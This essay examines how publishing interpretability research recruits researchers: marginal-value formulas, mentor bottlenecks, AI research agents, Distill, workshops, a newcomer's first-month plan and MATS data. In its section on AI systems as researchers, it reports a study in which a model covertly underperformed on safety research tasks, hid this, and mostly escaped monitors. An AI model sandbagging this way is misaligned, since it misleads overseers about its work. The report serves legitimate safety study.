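According to the formula, the next recruit adds about 0.8% of a unit of progress in a field of 122 people, and less than 0.2% in a field of 600. A person deciding whether to join could misjudge their contribution by a factor of five if they used the wrong headcount. But if a unit of progress would noticeably reduce the risk of a catastrophe, even 0.1% of it may be worth more than most careers achieve.

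The assumption fails for small groups. It implies that a lone researcher contributes nothing, since ln 1 = 0, so it is clearly not meant for groups near that size. Some research also needs a minimum number of people. The search for a hidden goal that Marks and colleagues organised at Anthropic needed some researchers to plant the goal and four teams to look for it. When a group is one person short of such a minimum, the next to join may add more than everyone before. Interpretability as a whole surely has enough people to be past this point, but a new branch of it may not.

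The formula also assumes that all researchers are equally able. If they aren't, and the field's total ability equals that of N average researchers, a recruit with a times the average ability adds about ka/N. Someone with twenty times the average ability who joins a field of a thousand adds about 0.02k, twice as much as an average person who joins a field of a hundred. Nanda thinks there is a big difference between the best junior researchers and merely decent ones. If he is right, the number of recruits matters less than whether they include the few exceptional ones. A recruit who takes up a supervisor's time and produces little may even slow the field down.

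Finally, a field can open new problems as it grows. Amodei thought the circuit results of 2025 had opened many directions that researchers could pursue at once. If a field of a thousand people has ten equally good problems, with a hundred people on each, the next recruit adds as much as in a field of a hundred with one such problem. But if each step has to wait for the one before it, even many extra people can do little to shorten the work.

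### Crowding relative to other safety work

Amodei urges Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability, and adds that Anthropic will try to gain a commercial advantage from it if they don't. He thinks the field suits academics and independent researchers because it resembles basic science and much of the work needs little computing power. He particularly recommends it to neuroscientists, who can collect data from an artificial network much more easily than from a brain. He thinks the field is more likely to succeed if the whole scientific community takes part.

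He also suspected that some academics were resisting the subject. A footnote mentions reports that ICML, another large machine learning conference, had rejected a popular mechanistic interpretability workshop on what looked like a pretext. If there was resistance, it didn't last, since ICML hosted a workshop on the subject in 2026.

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that anyone trying to distribute people efficiently across AI safety should expect interpretability to be "disproportionately oversubscribed". He calls it a nerd snipe, slang for a problem so absorbing that technical people struggle to leave it alone. It also has better teaching materials than newer areas, and some of its researchers are good at making it sound exciting, while he thinks most AI safety researchers are bad at marketing. His opinion deserves some weight because he leads an interpretability team and might be expected to favour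 his own subject.

He considers areas such as AI control and model organisms more neglected. AI control looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to undermine its developers. Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the result. He also worries that too few people work on making AI safe in the first place, for instance through scalable oversight, which means supervising models on tasks that people can't easily check.

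The 2025 headcount roughly supports him. It lists 11 full-time staff at organisations labelled "AI control", ten of them at Redwood Research, compared with the 122 in interpretability. If progress in each area followed the logarithmic formula with the same k, a recruit to control would add about eleven times as much as one to interpretability, so interpretability would have to be about eleven times as valuable to make up the difference. The real ratio is probably smaller, since organisations with other labels also work on control, but only a large error would reverse the conclusion.

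Interpretability was already a favourite before Nanda made this complaint. *Big Picture AI Safety* summarises interviews with 17 AI safety experts, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. They were most excited about mechanistic interpretability, governance research and testing models from the outside. The interviewees were not a representative sample, but such experts would often have recommended interpretability to newcomers who asked them for advice.

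Amodei and Nanda are partly answering different questions. Amodei compares interpretability with the rest of AI research, while Nanda compares it with the rest of AI safety. Nanda also thinks a much larger share of AI researchers should work on safety, in every area, and he wants more talented people in interpretability. On either view, interpretability gains when someone leaves ordinary machine learning for it. They could disagree about someone who would otherwise have worked on control, but Amodei doesn't discuss that case.

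The dispute therefore depends a good deal on what recruits would have done otherwise. Nanda thinks many people who now work on interpretability would not have done any safety research without its appeal, and that he may be one of them. If he is right, this appeal crowds the field but also brings more people into AI safety, and not every newcomer is a loss to a more neglected area.

Nanda's other qualification is about personal fit. He thinks people in AI safety often treat researchers as more interchangeable than they are. He finds the problems of interpretability beautiful and likes getting results quickly, and expects he would be much less effective in another area. He says someone with no strong preference should probably choose a more neglected area. He has given people this advice, and was pleased that Cody Rushing, whom he had supervised, went on to work on control at Redwood.

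Wiblin found it hard to believe that a person of 19 or 20 could be so much better suited to one kind of safety research than another. Nanda conceded that he had no trial data. His impression was that some excellent people would succeed almost anywhere, while others depend on a particular strength, such as a gift for experiments, that matters less in some areas. Since people judge their own fit badly, he wants them to try several areas and apply widely. This is sensible advice, and it also guards against a weakness in the argument from fit, which is that newcomers already fascinated by interpretability would like to believe it.

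### Mentors, jobs and computing power

More applicants do not automatically mean more researchers. Nanda says teams can grow only so fast and experienced people have limited time for hiring and mentoring. MATS Research, which runs the MATS programme, heard much the same about AI safety in general when it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025.

Suppose that a suitable people apply in a year, that m senior researchers are willing to supervise, and that each can supervise c newcomers properly. The number who can enter is then

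min(a, mc).

When a is greater than mc, another applicant cannot enlarge the field. At best they take a place from someone slightly weaker, and the field gains only the difference in their ability.

The interviews suggest that much of AI safety is in this position. Many talented junior researchers want to enter, but organisations have too few senior people to train them, even where they have the money to pay them. Employers therefore prefer people who need little supervision. They rely most on recommendations from trusted colleagues who have worked with the applicant, which they find more informative than credentials, interviews or even publications. A few large organisations had room for more people but no permission to hire them.

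MATS Research acknowledges that these are impressions from conversations, and most of the interviewees were not hiring specifically for interpretability. MATS also trains newcomers and was asking for donations at the time, so it has an interest in concluding that newcomers need better preparation. Its report that there are too few places for the people it trains is easier to believe, because a training organisation has little to gain from saying so.

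If the account is right, interpretability can be short of researchers and have too many applicants at the same time, because it lacks people who can choose a good problem and guide others through it. A neuroscience professor who changes subject and brings a few students increases m, whereas another beginner only increases a. The case for Amodei's call to established academics is therefore stronger than the case for a general call to newcomers. Beginners may become mentors later, but this takes years. Recruiting them would help within the five to ten years he gave for a reliable method of diagnosis, but hardly at all within the 6 to 18 months that Lindsey has since made a priority at Anthropic.

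Investors have funded some of the jobs. Goodfire raised $50 million in 2025, and Nanda was baffled that an interpretability start-up could raise that much without a product. But some jobs at AI companies are hard for outsiders to get. MATS Research distinguishes research on new safety methods from the engineering that builds them into products without making the products worse. Companies mostly fill the engineering jobs from their existing staff, who know the systems. If interpretability becomes a routine part of monitoring models, more of its jobs may be engineering jobs like these.

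Computing power is less of an obstacle at first. A beginner can reproduce a published result with a free online notebook and a small open-weight model, and Nanda recommends doing so. Computing power becomes a limit in more advanced work. Nanda describes transcoders as "ludicrously expensive", and Anthropic used a related method in the Dallas study. Outsiders can't run such methods on the leading companies' private models, whatever their budget. The low cost of starting also worsens the shortage of mentors, since many people can reach the point of needing one.

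### AI systems as researchers

AI systems now do part of this work, and they could change the value of a recruit in two quite different ways. Suppose they make every researcher r times as productive. Progress becomes

P = k ln(rn) = k ln r + k ln n,

and another person still adds about k/n. The tools help everyone, but they leave the case for recruiting exactly as strong as before. Now suppose instead that AI agents do the work of A independent researchers. Progress becomes k ln(n + A), and another person adds only about k/(n + A). In a field of 200 people with agents equal to another 1,800, a recruit's contribution falls from 0.5% of a unit to 0.05%.

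Interpretability is unusually easy to automate. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan (2025) calls it "a dream problem for research agents", because the experiments run entirely on computers and researchers can test a finding by changing the model and seeing what happens. Goodfire reported in *You and your research agent* (October 2025) that all its researchers and engineers used AI tools every day.

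*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system that automates two tasks people used to do by hand. One agent proposes competing explanations of a feature and tests them on specially written prompts, and another looks for new features worth explaining. The system produced better explanations than the usual method, in which a model writes a single description from examples.

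*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) compared ten AI agents with human experts. Each agent received a concept, such as text in Portuguese, and the 131,072 features of a sparse autoencoder for one of Google's Gemma models. The agent wrote test passages, saw which features responded, and chose the one that seemed to represent the concept best. The researchers scored its choice on how strongly the feature responded compared with the others, how well it separated the concept from near misses such as English text about Portuguese, and how far turning it up made the model express the concept.

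The best agent, Kimi K3, averaged 65.8 over 20 concepts, while features chosen by experts averaged 85.6. Kimi K3 came close to the experts at separating concepts from near misses, with 92.9 against 98.9. But no agent scored above 31.5 for changing what the model wrote, while the experts' features scored 57.8. The agents often designed good comparisons and then misread the results. Newer models would probably do better, since the scores closely followed the agents' general ability and the test did not include the strongest models of late 2026. The test also gave the agents the concept and a fixed set of features to search, whereas a researcher usually has to decide what is worth looking for.

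Models are improving fastest at work that a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures public models by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. The horizon now reaches up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and on METR's largely software tasks it is doubling about every 3.6 months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the same project also tested the models' judgment by asking them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Designing evaluations resembles a central part of interpretability, devising tests that would show a plausible explanation to be wrong.

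The research group Epoch AI has tested AI models on its own staff's work. In a February 2026 test by one of its researchers, the models failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that by October the best models met about two-thirds of the marking criteria. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but that none of six models reached the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and had trouble recognising which findings were important. Scores have risen fast, so these weaknesses may not last.

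For now the evidence fits the first formula better, with AI making researchers more productive without replacing them. According to Newsroom America, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that AI was speeding up research at the company, possibly by a factor of two. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. In the logarithmic formula, doubling everyone's productivity has the same effect as doubling the number of people. But the estimate is for AI research in general. If AI speeds up building models as much as studying them, interpretability gains no ground in Amodei's race.

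AI may speed up safety research less than capabilities research. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of the graded items in a set of coding tasks presented as capabilities work, but only about 10% in matching tasks presented as safety research. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The gap was associated with the model's ethical doubts about some of the tasks, such as teaching other models to evade monitoring, so ordinary interpretability research may be less affected. Even so, a laboratory that uses AI to inspect AI needs people who can tell when an agent has done poor work.

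This kind of checking is already a bottleneck. Chenhao Tan said that during 2025 the hard part had shifted from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting their output. He built a system that checks whether an agent followed its plan, whether the experiments give the same results when repeated, and whether the findings hold more widely. Such systems may take over some of the checking, but a researcher still has to decide whether the question was a good one.

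The people MATS Research interviewed said senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than junior ones, who often accept badly designed code that someone later has to rewrite. They expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, and more people who can choose a research direction and supervise AI systems. The field already lacks this ability, which junior researchers have traditionally developed by doing the work that agents are taking over.

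## How a published paper brings someone into the field

Emmanuel Ameisen followed interpretability from outside the field while he worked at Anthropic on fine-tuning, the further training that prepares a model for use. Like many people, he found interpretability papers fascinating and often beautiful. In *The Utility of Interpretability*, a 2025 Latent Space podcast interview, he said that this fascination eventually led him to change jobs. As models improved, he also became more eager to know how they worked. He became the lead author of *Circuit Tracing*, the methods paper that accompanied the Dallas study.

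This is roughly what researchers hope for when they publish to recruit. But Ameisen had years of experience in applied machine learning and worked at the same company as the people he wanted to join. Most readers start further from the field. They have to notice the work, become interested enough to try it, reproduce a result, extend it, share their findings publicly, and persuade someone to hire or supervise them. People drop out at every step, and publication helps differently at each.

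### From reading to a first experiment

Ameisen agreed with his interviewer that people usually discover the field through Olah's blog. He thought the natural next step was Distill, an online journal that Olah founded, followed by the Transformer Circuits Thread and the work of many other groups. Anthropic also presents its research at several levels of detail. It released the circuit-tracing work as a two-minute video and a blog post for a wide audience, and as two long papers. Few people would start with the papers, but someone who liked the video could work up to them.

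Going from reading a paper to testing its ideas usually takes a lot of work, and Distill's editors tried to reduce it. Some of their articles had interactive diagrams, each with a link to a notebook, a web page where readers could run and change the diagram's code without installing anything. Distill (2018) reports that over 6,000 readers opened these notebooks, about 3% of those who viewed the articles that linked to them, which implies roughly 200,000 readers in total. The articles covered machine learning in general, and many readers probably only wanted an explanation. Still, opening a notebook takes one click, so the share who ran an experiment of their own must have been smaller.

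The effect of several such losses is easy to underestimate. If R people read a paper and a fraction p of those who reach each step completes it, the number who enter the field is

N = R × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ.

Of the 200,000 readers, 3% opened a notebook. If 5% of those finished a small project, 10% of those published it, and 10% of those who published found a job or a mentor, three of the 200,000 would become researchers. Only the 3% was measured, and the other percentages are assumptions.

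According to the formula, doubling the share of people who complete any one step has the same effect as doubling the readership. In practice it probably has a larger effect, because the extra readers a publicity campaign reaches are likely to be less interested than the original ones. The exception is the last step, where the number of places limits how many people can enter.

Some interested readers never run an experiment because they keep reading. Nanda considers this a common mistake among academic types, who may spend months on papers before they write any code. One recent graduate told him that they kept following links from one article to the next, and each article made a different plan seem better than the last. Another persuasive paper would not have helped this reader much. Nanda advised trying a small project for a weekend, which he thinks teaches people more about whether they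 want to do the work than a lot of reading does.

### The two groups Olah wanted to recruit

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes two ways Olah saw in 2019 to enlarge the field. One was to persuade existing machine-learning researchers to switch. The other was to bring in people from neuroscience and from systems biology, which studies how the many parts of a living thing work together.

He hoped that machine learning would have many researchers who simply catalogued what models contain, as well as those who deliberately designed models. His team had already found one circuit that recurs in many image models. It detects left-facing and right-facing dogs separately, then combines the two to recognise a dog facing either way.

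Olah thought machine-learning researchers had three reasons to move into interpretability. Few laboratories could afford to train the largest models, and interpretability offered everyone else a way to stay relevant. The field had many easy unsolved problems, so a newcomer could expect impressive results within a few years. The work also suited people who cared about traditional scientific virtues, which he thought the rest of machine learning somewhat neglected.

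Neuroscientists and systems biologists would bring useful skills, since they already study connections and pathways in brains and cells and have standards for deciding when the evidence for a circuit is good enough. Olah expected them to find funding, much easier experiments and plenty of publishable results in interpretability. Amodei made a similar appeal to neuroscientists in 2025, adding that they could apply some of the conclusions to the brain.

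Newcomers can still do interpretability research without much compute. Ameisen points out that many interpretability papers use open models, some small enough to run on a laptop. He also thinks newcomers have relatively few concepts to learn, because the field is young. But the easy problems have changed. Nanda wrote in 2025 that researchers had published so many circuits that finding another was no longer enough for a good paper. A newcomer now has to use the circuit to show something deeper about the model. Some easy problems surely remain, especially around new methods, but someone who reads the early papers could look for them in the wrong places.

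Nanda's own success also depended partly on conditions that later entrants don't have. He told 80,000 Hours that it was mostly luck. He entered mechanistic interpretability when many people were excited about it but hardly anyone worked in it, and in a field that grows so fast, a person can soon be among the most experienced. He has no PhD and thinks his career would have been far less successful if he had tried to get one. Someone who joins in 2026 can still do good work, but several hundred people will have started before them.

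### Academic credit

An academic who is convinced by all of this may still be unable to move into the field without harming their career. According to Hubinger's account of Olah's views, universities hire and promote machine-learning researchers largely for conference papers. Conference reviewers mostly want a method that beats the previous best score on a standard test, or occasionally a theoretical proof, and a careful explanation of what an existing network does is neither.

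Olah founded Distill to publish explanations and visualisations of machine learning, with the interactive diagrams that interpretability often needs. It was a peer-reviewed journal so that other researchers would cite the articles and employers would count them as publications. Hubinger calls it an "adapter" between the usual way of judging research and the kind of work Olah wanted to encourage.

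By August 2018, a little over a year after its formal launch, Distill had published 12 papers and attracted more than a million readers. One was Gabriel Goh's *Why Momentum Really Works*, an interactive explanation of a method for training models. The papers averaged 23 citations, which would have put Distill in the top 2% of journals in a standard index. The editors admitted that the comparison flattered Distill, since a journal that publishes very little can more easily select only papers that make an impact. They also avoided articles that too closely resembled papers published elsewhere, because they feared people would otherwise treat Distill as a blog.

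The Circuits series was Distill's most direct attempt to recruit interpretability researchers. Olah and his colleagues began it in March 2020 with *Zoom In*, an essay arguing that researchers could study individual neurons and the connections between them. The team had chosen InceptionV1, an image model whose roughly 10,000 neurons seemed few enough for a group to examine one by one. *Zoom In* invited interested readers to join the project on Distill's Slack.

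The series invited readers to a channel where people who didn't know where to start could ask for a small project. They could also suggest short articles on a single circuit or family of neurons, which the series would publish alongside criticism from experts in neighbouring fields. A reader could therefore find a manageable task, help and somewhere to publish in one place. The series eventually had nine articles and nine named participants. That is few participants for such an open project, although the count leaves out anyone who learned from the channel and then worked elsewhere.

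In July 2021 the editors of Distill announced that it would stop publishing for a year, and perhaps for good. Olah, Cammarata and two others explained in Distill (2021) that they no longer believed the theory behind the journal. More liberal institutions seemed to take good articles seriously wherever they appeared, and Distill's status as a journal did not sway conservative ones. The editors also doubted that the lack of a venue had held authors back. The articles took a great deal of effort, and few people had both the scientific and design skills to write them.

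The work had exhausted the editors, who were volunteers with other jobs. They had sometimes spent more than 50 hours improving a single early article, and then had to decide whether to accept the work of someone they had mentored. Their advice often came too late to change the basis of an article. Critics saw a kind of corruption when the editors published their own articles, so the editors held back several they thought readers would value.

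Distill's editors had no measurements showing that the journal had failed to change how institutions judged research. But their change of mind is fairly persuasive because they had worked for years on the assumption that it would succeed. Their account also suggests that authors mainly got mentoring from Distill, and an open call for submissions is a poor way to provide that. A mentor can do more by joining a project early and taking on only as many people as they can help.

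The editors recommended that most authors publish their own work online. Olah's line of research had moved to Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread by December 2021, according to the timeline in Wiegreffe (2024). Self-publishing works well for people at a company that values the research, but it is less useful to an academic who needs to satisfy a promotion committee.

### The disputed conference workshop

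Workshops at established conferences offered academics another source of credit. *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024) announced the first academic workshop on the subject, and described it as a sign that the field was already gaining legitimacy and as a good chance for field-building. The organisers invited software, datasets, negative results and explanations of existing work as well as ordinary papers. Distill had wanted academics to take much of this material seriously.

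The following April, Amodei complained about the ICML workshop's reported rejection, citing it as an example of "substantial cultural resistance in academia". He thought the rejection was self-defeating, if the reports were true, because academics were looking for ways to remain relevant in AI. He did not say who had reported it or what reasons the conference had given.

The dates suggest that he meant the 2025 conference. The rejection may have an innocent explanation, since many workshops apply. ICML received about 150 proposals for 2025 and 247 for 2026, when it accepted 44 (ICML, 2026). If it accepted a similar number in 2025, it rejected about 70% of proposals, probably including some popular ones. This doesn't show that the stated reasons were good, but when most proposals are rejected, a rejection is weak evidence of hostility.

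ICML hosted a workshop called Actionable Interpretability that year, so it had not shut out the subject. *Is Interpretability for Control or for Science*, an attendee's account, reports that someone at the closing panel asked how to interest researchers in other fields who often consider interpretability not that useful. One panellist replied, not very seriously, that there was no need to convince anyone to join. The question suggests that doubts about usefulness, which better results could answer, are more of an obstacle than cultural prejudice.

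The mechanistic interpretability workshop took place at NeurIPS in 2025. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno then proposed a third workshop, partly to debate whether the field should pursue a full understanding of models or more practical goals, and ICML accepted it for 2026. Submissions rose from 143 in 2024 to 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026.

A workshop paper usually carries less weight than a conference paper because it is easier to get accepted. But publishing one has little downside, since the author can still submit the same work to a conference. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's call for papers, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), also asked for volunteers to review submissions, which is another way to get involved.

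### What a reader needs besides the paper

Someone who has decided to try interpretability needs much that a paper does not contain, and may also need some encouragement. Nanda and Jess Smith wrote a short guide to the necessary skills because people are often intimidated by AI research and "wildly overestimate" what they have to know. The most useful mathematics, by far, is linear algebra, which deals with lists and tables of numbers.

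The reader also needs code for recording and changing a model's activations during a run, which two free libraries provide. TransformerLens suits models of up to about 9 billion parameters, while nnsight works better with larger ones. The nnsight developers also host some models, including one with 405 billion parameters, so users can study a model too large for their own computers.

Tutorials teach people how to use such libraries. ARENA, a set of coding exercises by Callum McDougall, takes learners from building a language model to the main interpretability techniques. Nanda also has a YouTube channel, which has a large audience according to The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*. In some videos he records himself doing research. This is useful because published papers tend to present a tidy argument, whereas Nanda says researchers often spend more than half of a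 project trying to work out what is happening.

Lists of open problems help people choose a topic. The review by Sharkey and colleagues is one of the broadest, and Nanda recommends it as a quick way to see what researchers are working on. But he warns newcomers not to defer to it too much, because its sections come from opinionated people who disagree with one another.

Finally, beginners need suitable models to study. An ordinary open-weight model is fine for many exercises, but its inner workings are unknown, so a beginner can't easily tell whether an explanation is right. Some researchers therefore release models with a planted secret. In one set, by Bartosz Cywiński, each model has learned a secret word. A beginner can try several techniques to discover the word and then check the answer.

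Anthropic's circuit-tracing release of May 2025 shows how much difference these additions make. Before it, most readers who admired the Dallas study could do little to build on it, because the method required a transcoder that was too expensive for them to train. With Anthropic's library and the Neuronpedia website, outsiders could trace circuits themselves, even without writing code, and test their explanations by changing features. The examples for Google's small Gemma model used transcoders that another project, Gemma Scope, had already trained and released.

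Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* reports that Anthropic spent significant time explaining its work to other interpretability organisations and helping them implement it properly. If experienced groups benefited from this help, a newcomer with only the paper would probably struggle.

### A newcomer's first month

In September 2025, Nanda advised newcomers to spend at most a month on the basics and then start doing research. He meant a full working month of about 200 hours, and he assumed they already knew Python and some introductory machine learning. He set no weekly timetable, but the month could go as follows.

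In the first week, the newcomer revises linear algebra and builds a small language model similar to GPT-2, using the first ARENA chapter. They can ask an AI model to explain things, set exercises and criticise their answers, but they should write the code themselves, because the aim is to learn what happens at each layer.

They spend the second week learning a library and practising activation patching, which involves running a model on two prompts, copying some activations from one run into the other, and seeing whether the answer changes. If copying a few activations changes the answer from "Paris" to "Rome", those activations probably carry information about the city.

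In the third week, the newcomer learns to use linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a property, such as whether a sentence is true, from the activations alone. The newcomer also learns to use a sparse autoencoder someone else has trained, and to look up the texts that activate a feature most strongly.

Nanda suggests an exercise that brings several of these skills together. The newcomer has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, and runs all of them through GPT-2. Let h(x) be the activations at a middle layer for prompt x, averaged over the words. The difference between the two groups is

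v = (1/32) Σ h(happy prompt) − (1/32) Σ h(sad prompt).

This list of numbers is a steering vector, v. The newcomer adds it to the activations while GPT-2 generates text, replacing h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. Another model then rates how happy the text is. If the method works, the scores should go up.

A beginner could easily go wrong even in this small experiment. The activations for the first token of a prompt are often unusually large, so Nanda recommends leaving them out of the average. He also recommends trying many values of α, because the model's behaviour depends heavily on it. Beginners can also check whether a random vector of the same size has the same effect. Researchers once thought that a method for removing hazardous knowledge from a model relied on a meaningful vector, but others later found that a random one worked just as well.

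In the final week, the newcomer reads one paper closely and skims several others. They write a summary of the first paper, explaining what problem it addresses and why that problem matters. By the end of the month, they should move on to research, even if they don't feel ready.

A newcomer's first project could be to reproduce the finding that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses a request. The calculation is much like the one for finding a happiness direction. The original prompts are available, so the newcomer can then repeat the experiment on another model without collecting new data. Looking for a direction that controls a different behaviour is harder, because they would have to write suitable prompts themselves.

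### Extending a published result

Nanda recommends two to four weeks of such projects, each lasting one to five days. People learn to write and debug experiments fairly quickly, because they find out within hours whether something worked, but they take far longer to learn which ideas are good. Nanda therefore tells newcomers to "cheat" by extending a published paper or taking an idea from a mentor. A large literature helps here, since it contains thousands of experiments they could vary.

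Many newcomers waste time looking for the best possible project. Others choose a paper to extend that is too technical or needs too much computing power. Such papers may well be the most impressive, so the ones that attract people to the field are not always the ones they should extend.

Newcomers also choose topics that experienced researchers have abandoned. Nanda describes a series of fads, each popular for a year or so. One was the study of tiny models trained on artificial tasks, to which he had contributed. He thinks the field has learned what it could from these models, and he no longer recommends the subject. By 2025 he thought the same of small improvements to sparse autoencoders. Newcomers reading the old papers may not realise that their authors have moved on.

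This is a weakness of recruiting through papers alone. A forum post or a recent list of open problems can correct the impression with fairly little effort. Nanda's own recommendations have also changed, and in December 2025 he pointed readers of his advice to newer posts about more practical research.

A failed reproduction can also discourage a beginner, who will naturally suspect that they made a mistake, though the paper may be wrong instead. Nanda thinks many papers are misleading or false, and is sure this is true of at least one he recently co-wrote. He considers a careful negative result better than a weak positive one, and often thinks well of people who are willing to publish negative results.

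After a few small projects, newcomers can try longer ones. Nanda suggests working for one or two weeks at a time, then dropping the project unless it is going very well. Many people will stop altogether around this stage, some for reasons unrelated to the research. One reader told Nanda they had been learning about the subject since finding one of his videos. They enjoyed it and meant to continue, but would probably not apply to his mentoring programme because they were busy with their children.

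### Showing the work and finding a place

Nanda calls public research a newcomer's best credential. It shows that a person can finish a project and find something interesting, and he thinks people in the field care little whether the author was at a prestigious university. A blog post is the easiest thing to publish. If the post is good, turning it into a preprint takes only a little more work, although a first-time author needs an established author to vouch for them. Nanda believes most people overestimate how good a result has to be to become a preprint or workshop paper.

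His advice is already somewhat dated, because AI systems have made papers much easier to produce. The organisers of the 2026 workshop at ICML found that 24% of submissions had a single author, up from 9% two years earlier, and that these papers were more likely than others to read as if an AI model had written them. They rejected 59 of the 801 submissions before review, for incomprehensible abstracts or badly fabricated references. Over 90% of the papers they singled out as the best seemed to be mostly written by humans. The software they used to detect AI writing measures only style, and an author can do excellent research with AI help. But an employer can no longer assume that someone who has written a paper understands it.

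This probably makes personal recommendations more important, and the AI safety employers MATS Research interviewed in late 2025 already preferred them to publications. A paper can still help a newcomer get a recommendation, because it names people who work on the subject, and a reader who has extended their result has a good reason to contact them. Nanda suggests writing to the first author, who usually did most of the work, instead of the famous researcher at the end of the list. He tells everyone who asks him for mentoring to apply to MATS. Less prominent researchers are more likely to have time, and Josh Engels, a new member of Nanda's team, said he would welcome more such emails.

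Nanda advises people to start by asking a paper's author for something small, such as a conversation about the paper or comments on a project idea. It helps to link to work that builds on the author's own, because doing that work takes effort, whereas anyone can now have a language model write an intelligent-sounding email. If the conversation goes well, it may gradually turn into supervision.

Getting a job at a large company requires skills that this route doesn't teach well. Ameisen thinks most of a researcher's value lies in testing ideas quickly and interpreting the results correctly, and that people at Anthropic can move between teams because these abilities carry over. Nanda says weak engineering is one of the most common reasons his team turns down promising researchers. Newcomers usually learn by writing short experiments in a notebook, while his colleagues work in a large, complicated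 codebase shared with hundreds of others. He has little advice on preparing for this beyond finding a large codebase and learning to work in it, preferably alongside a more experienced programmer.

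## The evidence that publication attracts researchers

Ameisen's story shows that interpretability papers can lead someone into the field, but not how often this happens or whether Ameisen would have come anyway. "Publication attracts researchers" could also mean that reading the research makes people want to do it, that publishing helps an employer hire them, or that publishing increases the total amount of safety research. None of these implies the others. A paper could inspire a thousand people to apply for a hundred places that would have filled up regardless, and a company could use its papers to hire someone who was already doing the same work at a university.

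Each version of the claim needs its own evidence. Testing whether papers create interest would require comparing people who came across them with similar people who didn't, to see how many in each group later tried the work. One can test whether publishing helps an employer by comparing open and secretive employers on the pay scientists accept and how long they stay. The effect on the total is the hardest to measure, because it depends on what recruits gave up and whether someone else would have taken their place. The best evidence is about hiring, and most of it comes from outside AI.

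### Applicants to MATS and their later careers

MATS publishes detailed records of the people who use it to try to enter AI safety. Its summer 2026 programme ran for 12 weeks in Berkeley, in London and remotely. Each fellow had a mentor, a research manager, a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, and MATS covered housing, meals and travel. About 75% of fellows continue into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. For the programme starting in January 2027, MATS offers fellows $6,400 a month and, on technical tracks, up to $16,000 a month for computing.

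According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for summer 2026 and 126 (5.7%) received offers. A first screening by a language model removed about a tenth of them. Scores for research skills, technical ability and soft skills then removed most of the rest, and 804 people went on to apply to particular mentors. The mentors ranked 189 of these, 63 of whom went on a waiting list.

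There are more than 17 applicants for each offer, so a popular paper could improve the quality of fellows more than it increases their number. MATS (2026) found that mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four earlier cohorts, although the selection process changed, and concluded that quality depends more on who applies than on how MATS chooses among them. But mentors may judge each cohort against what they have come to expect, in which case steady ratings are weak evidence about quality.

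It is harder to tell how many applicants want to do interpretability. Of the 126 people with offers, 107 had chosen the empirical track, but that track also includes AI control and dangerous capability testing, and applicants could choose several tracks. A more specific but older figure comes from winter 2023–24, when MATS had 63 scholars and 20 mentors, and 52% of the scholars' presentations featured interpretability research. That share may have changed as other areas of safety research have grown.

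Most alumni who answer surveys have stayed in the field. In 2024, MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. One person (1.4%) was working on capabilities. After correcting an error, MATS added that two more alumni, who had replied late, were also working on capabilities.

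The share of all alumni still working on alignment could differ considerably from 78%, because most alumni didn't reply. The 72 respondents were 46% of about 157 alumni, and 56 of them still worked on alignment. The true share would be 36% if none of the others did and 90% if all of them did. People who have left a field are probably less likely to answer a survey about it, so the true share is likely somewhat below 78%.

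Later figures have similar problems. MATS ran another survey in the third quarter of 2025 and analysed 106 of the 123 responses. MATS gives no response rate, and its table and commentary differ on how many respondents work at safety organisations and which benefits of the programme respondents mentioned most. MATS advises treating the results as an upper bound. In its call for applications for autumn 2026, MATS says it has 527 alumni and that 80% of those who graduated before 2025 work in AI safety or security.

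None of this establishes that publication brought these people in. The 2024 survey results do not include how alumni first heard of the field. One respondent called MATS the most significant event of their life apart from reading the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky's long series of online essays, mostly about how to reason well. Writing can evidently change someone's life, but those essays are very different from a paper about circuits.

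The survey also found that 68% of respondents had themselves published alignment research during or after the programme, most often as a LessWrong post. One said that a workshop paper and the skills they had gained led directly to a job. At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, over 60% of scholars still considered their publication record an obstacle to a career in alignment. They had good reason to, since MATS found that publication record was the most consistent signal in applications across several cohorts. It was still a weak guide to performance, because everything in the applications together explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings.

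### What scientists will give up in order to publish

Economists have studied why companies publish science for much longer than anyone has studied recruitment to AI safety. *Why do firms publish?* (Rotolo, Camerani and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 164 studies and found that about a third discussed attracting and keeping researchers as a reason. Publishing lets a company's scientists show their ability and build relationships with others in their field, and it may let the company pay them less. But that third includes every study that mentioned the reason, and many only repeated it from earlier work.

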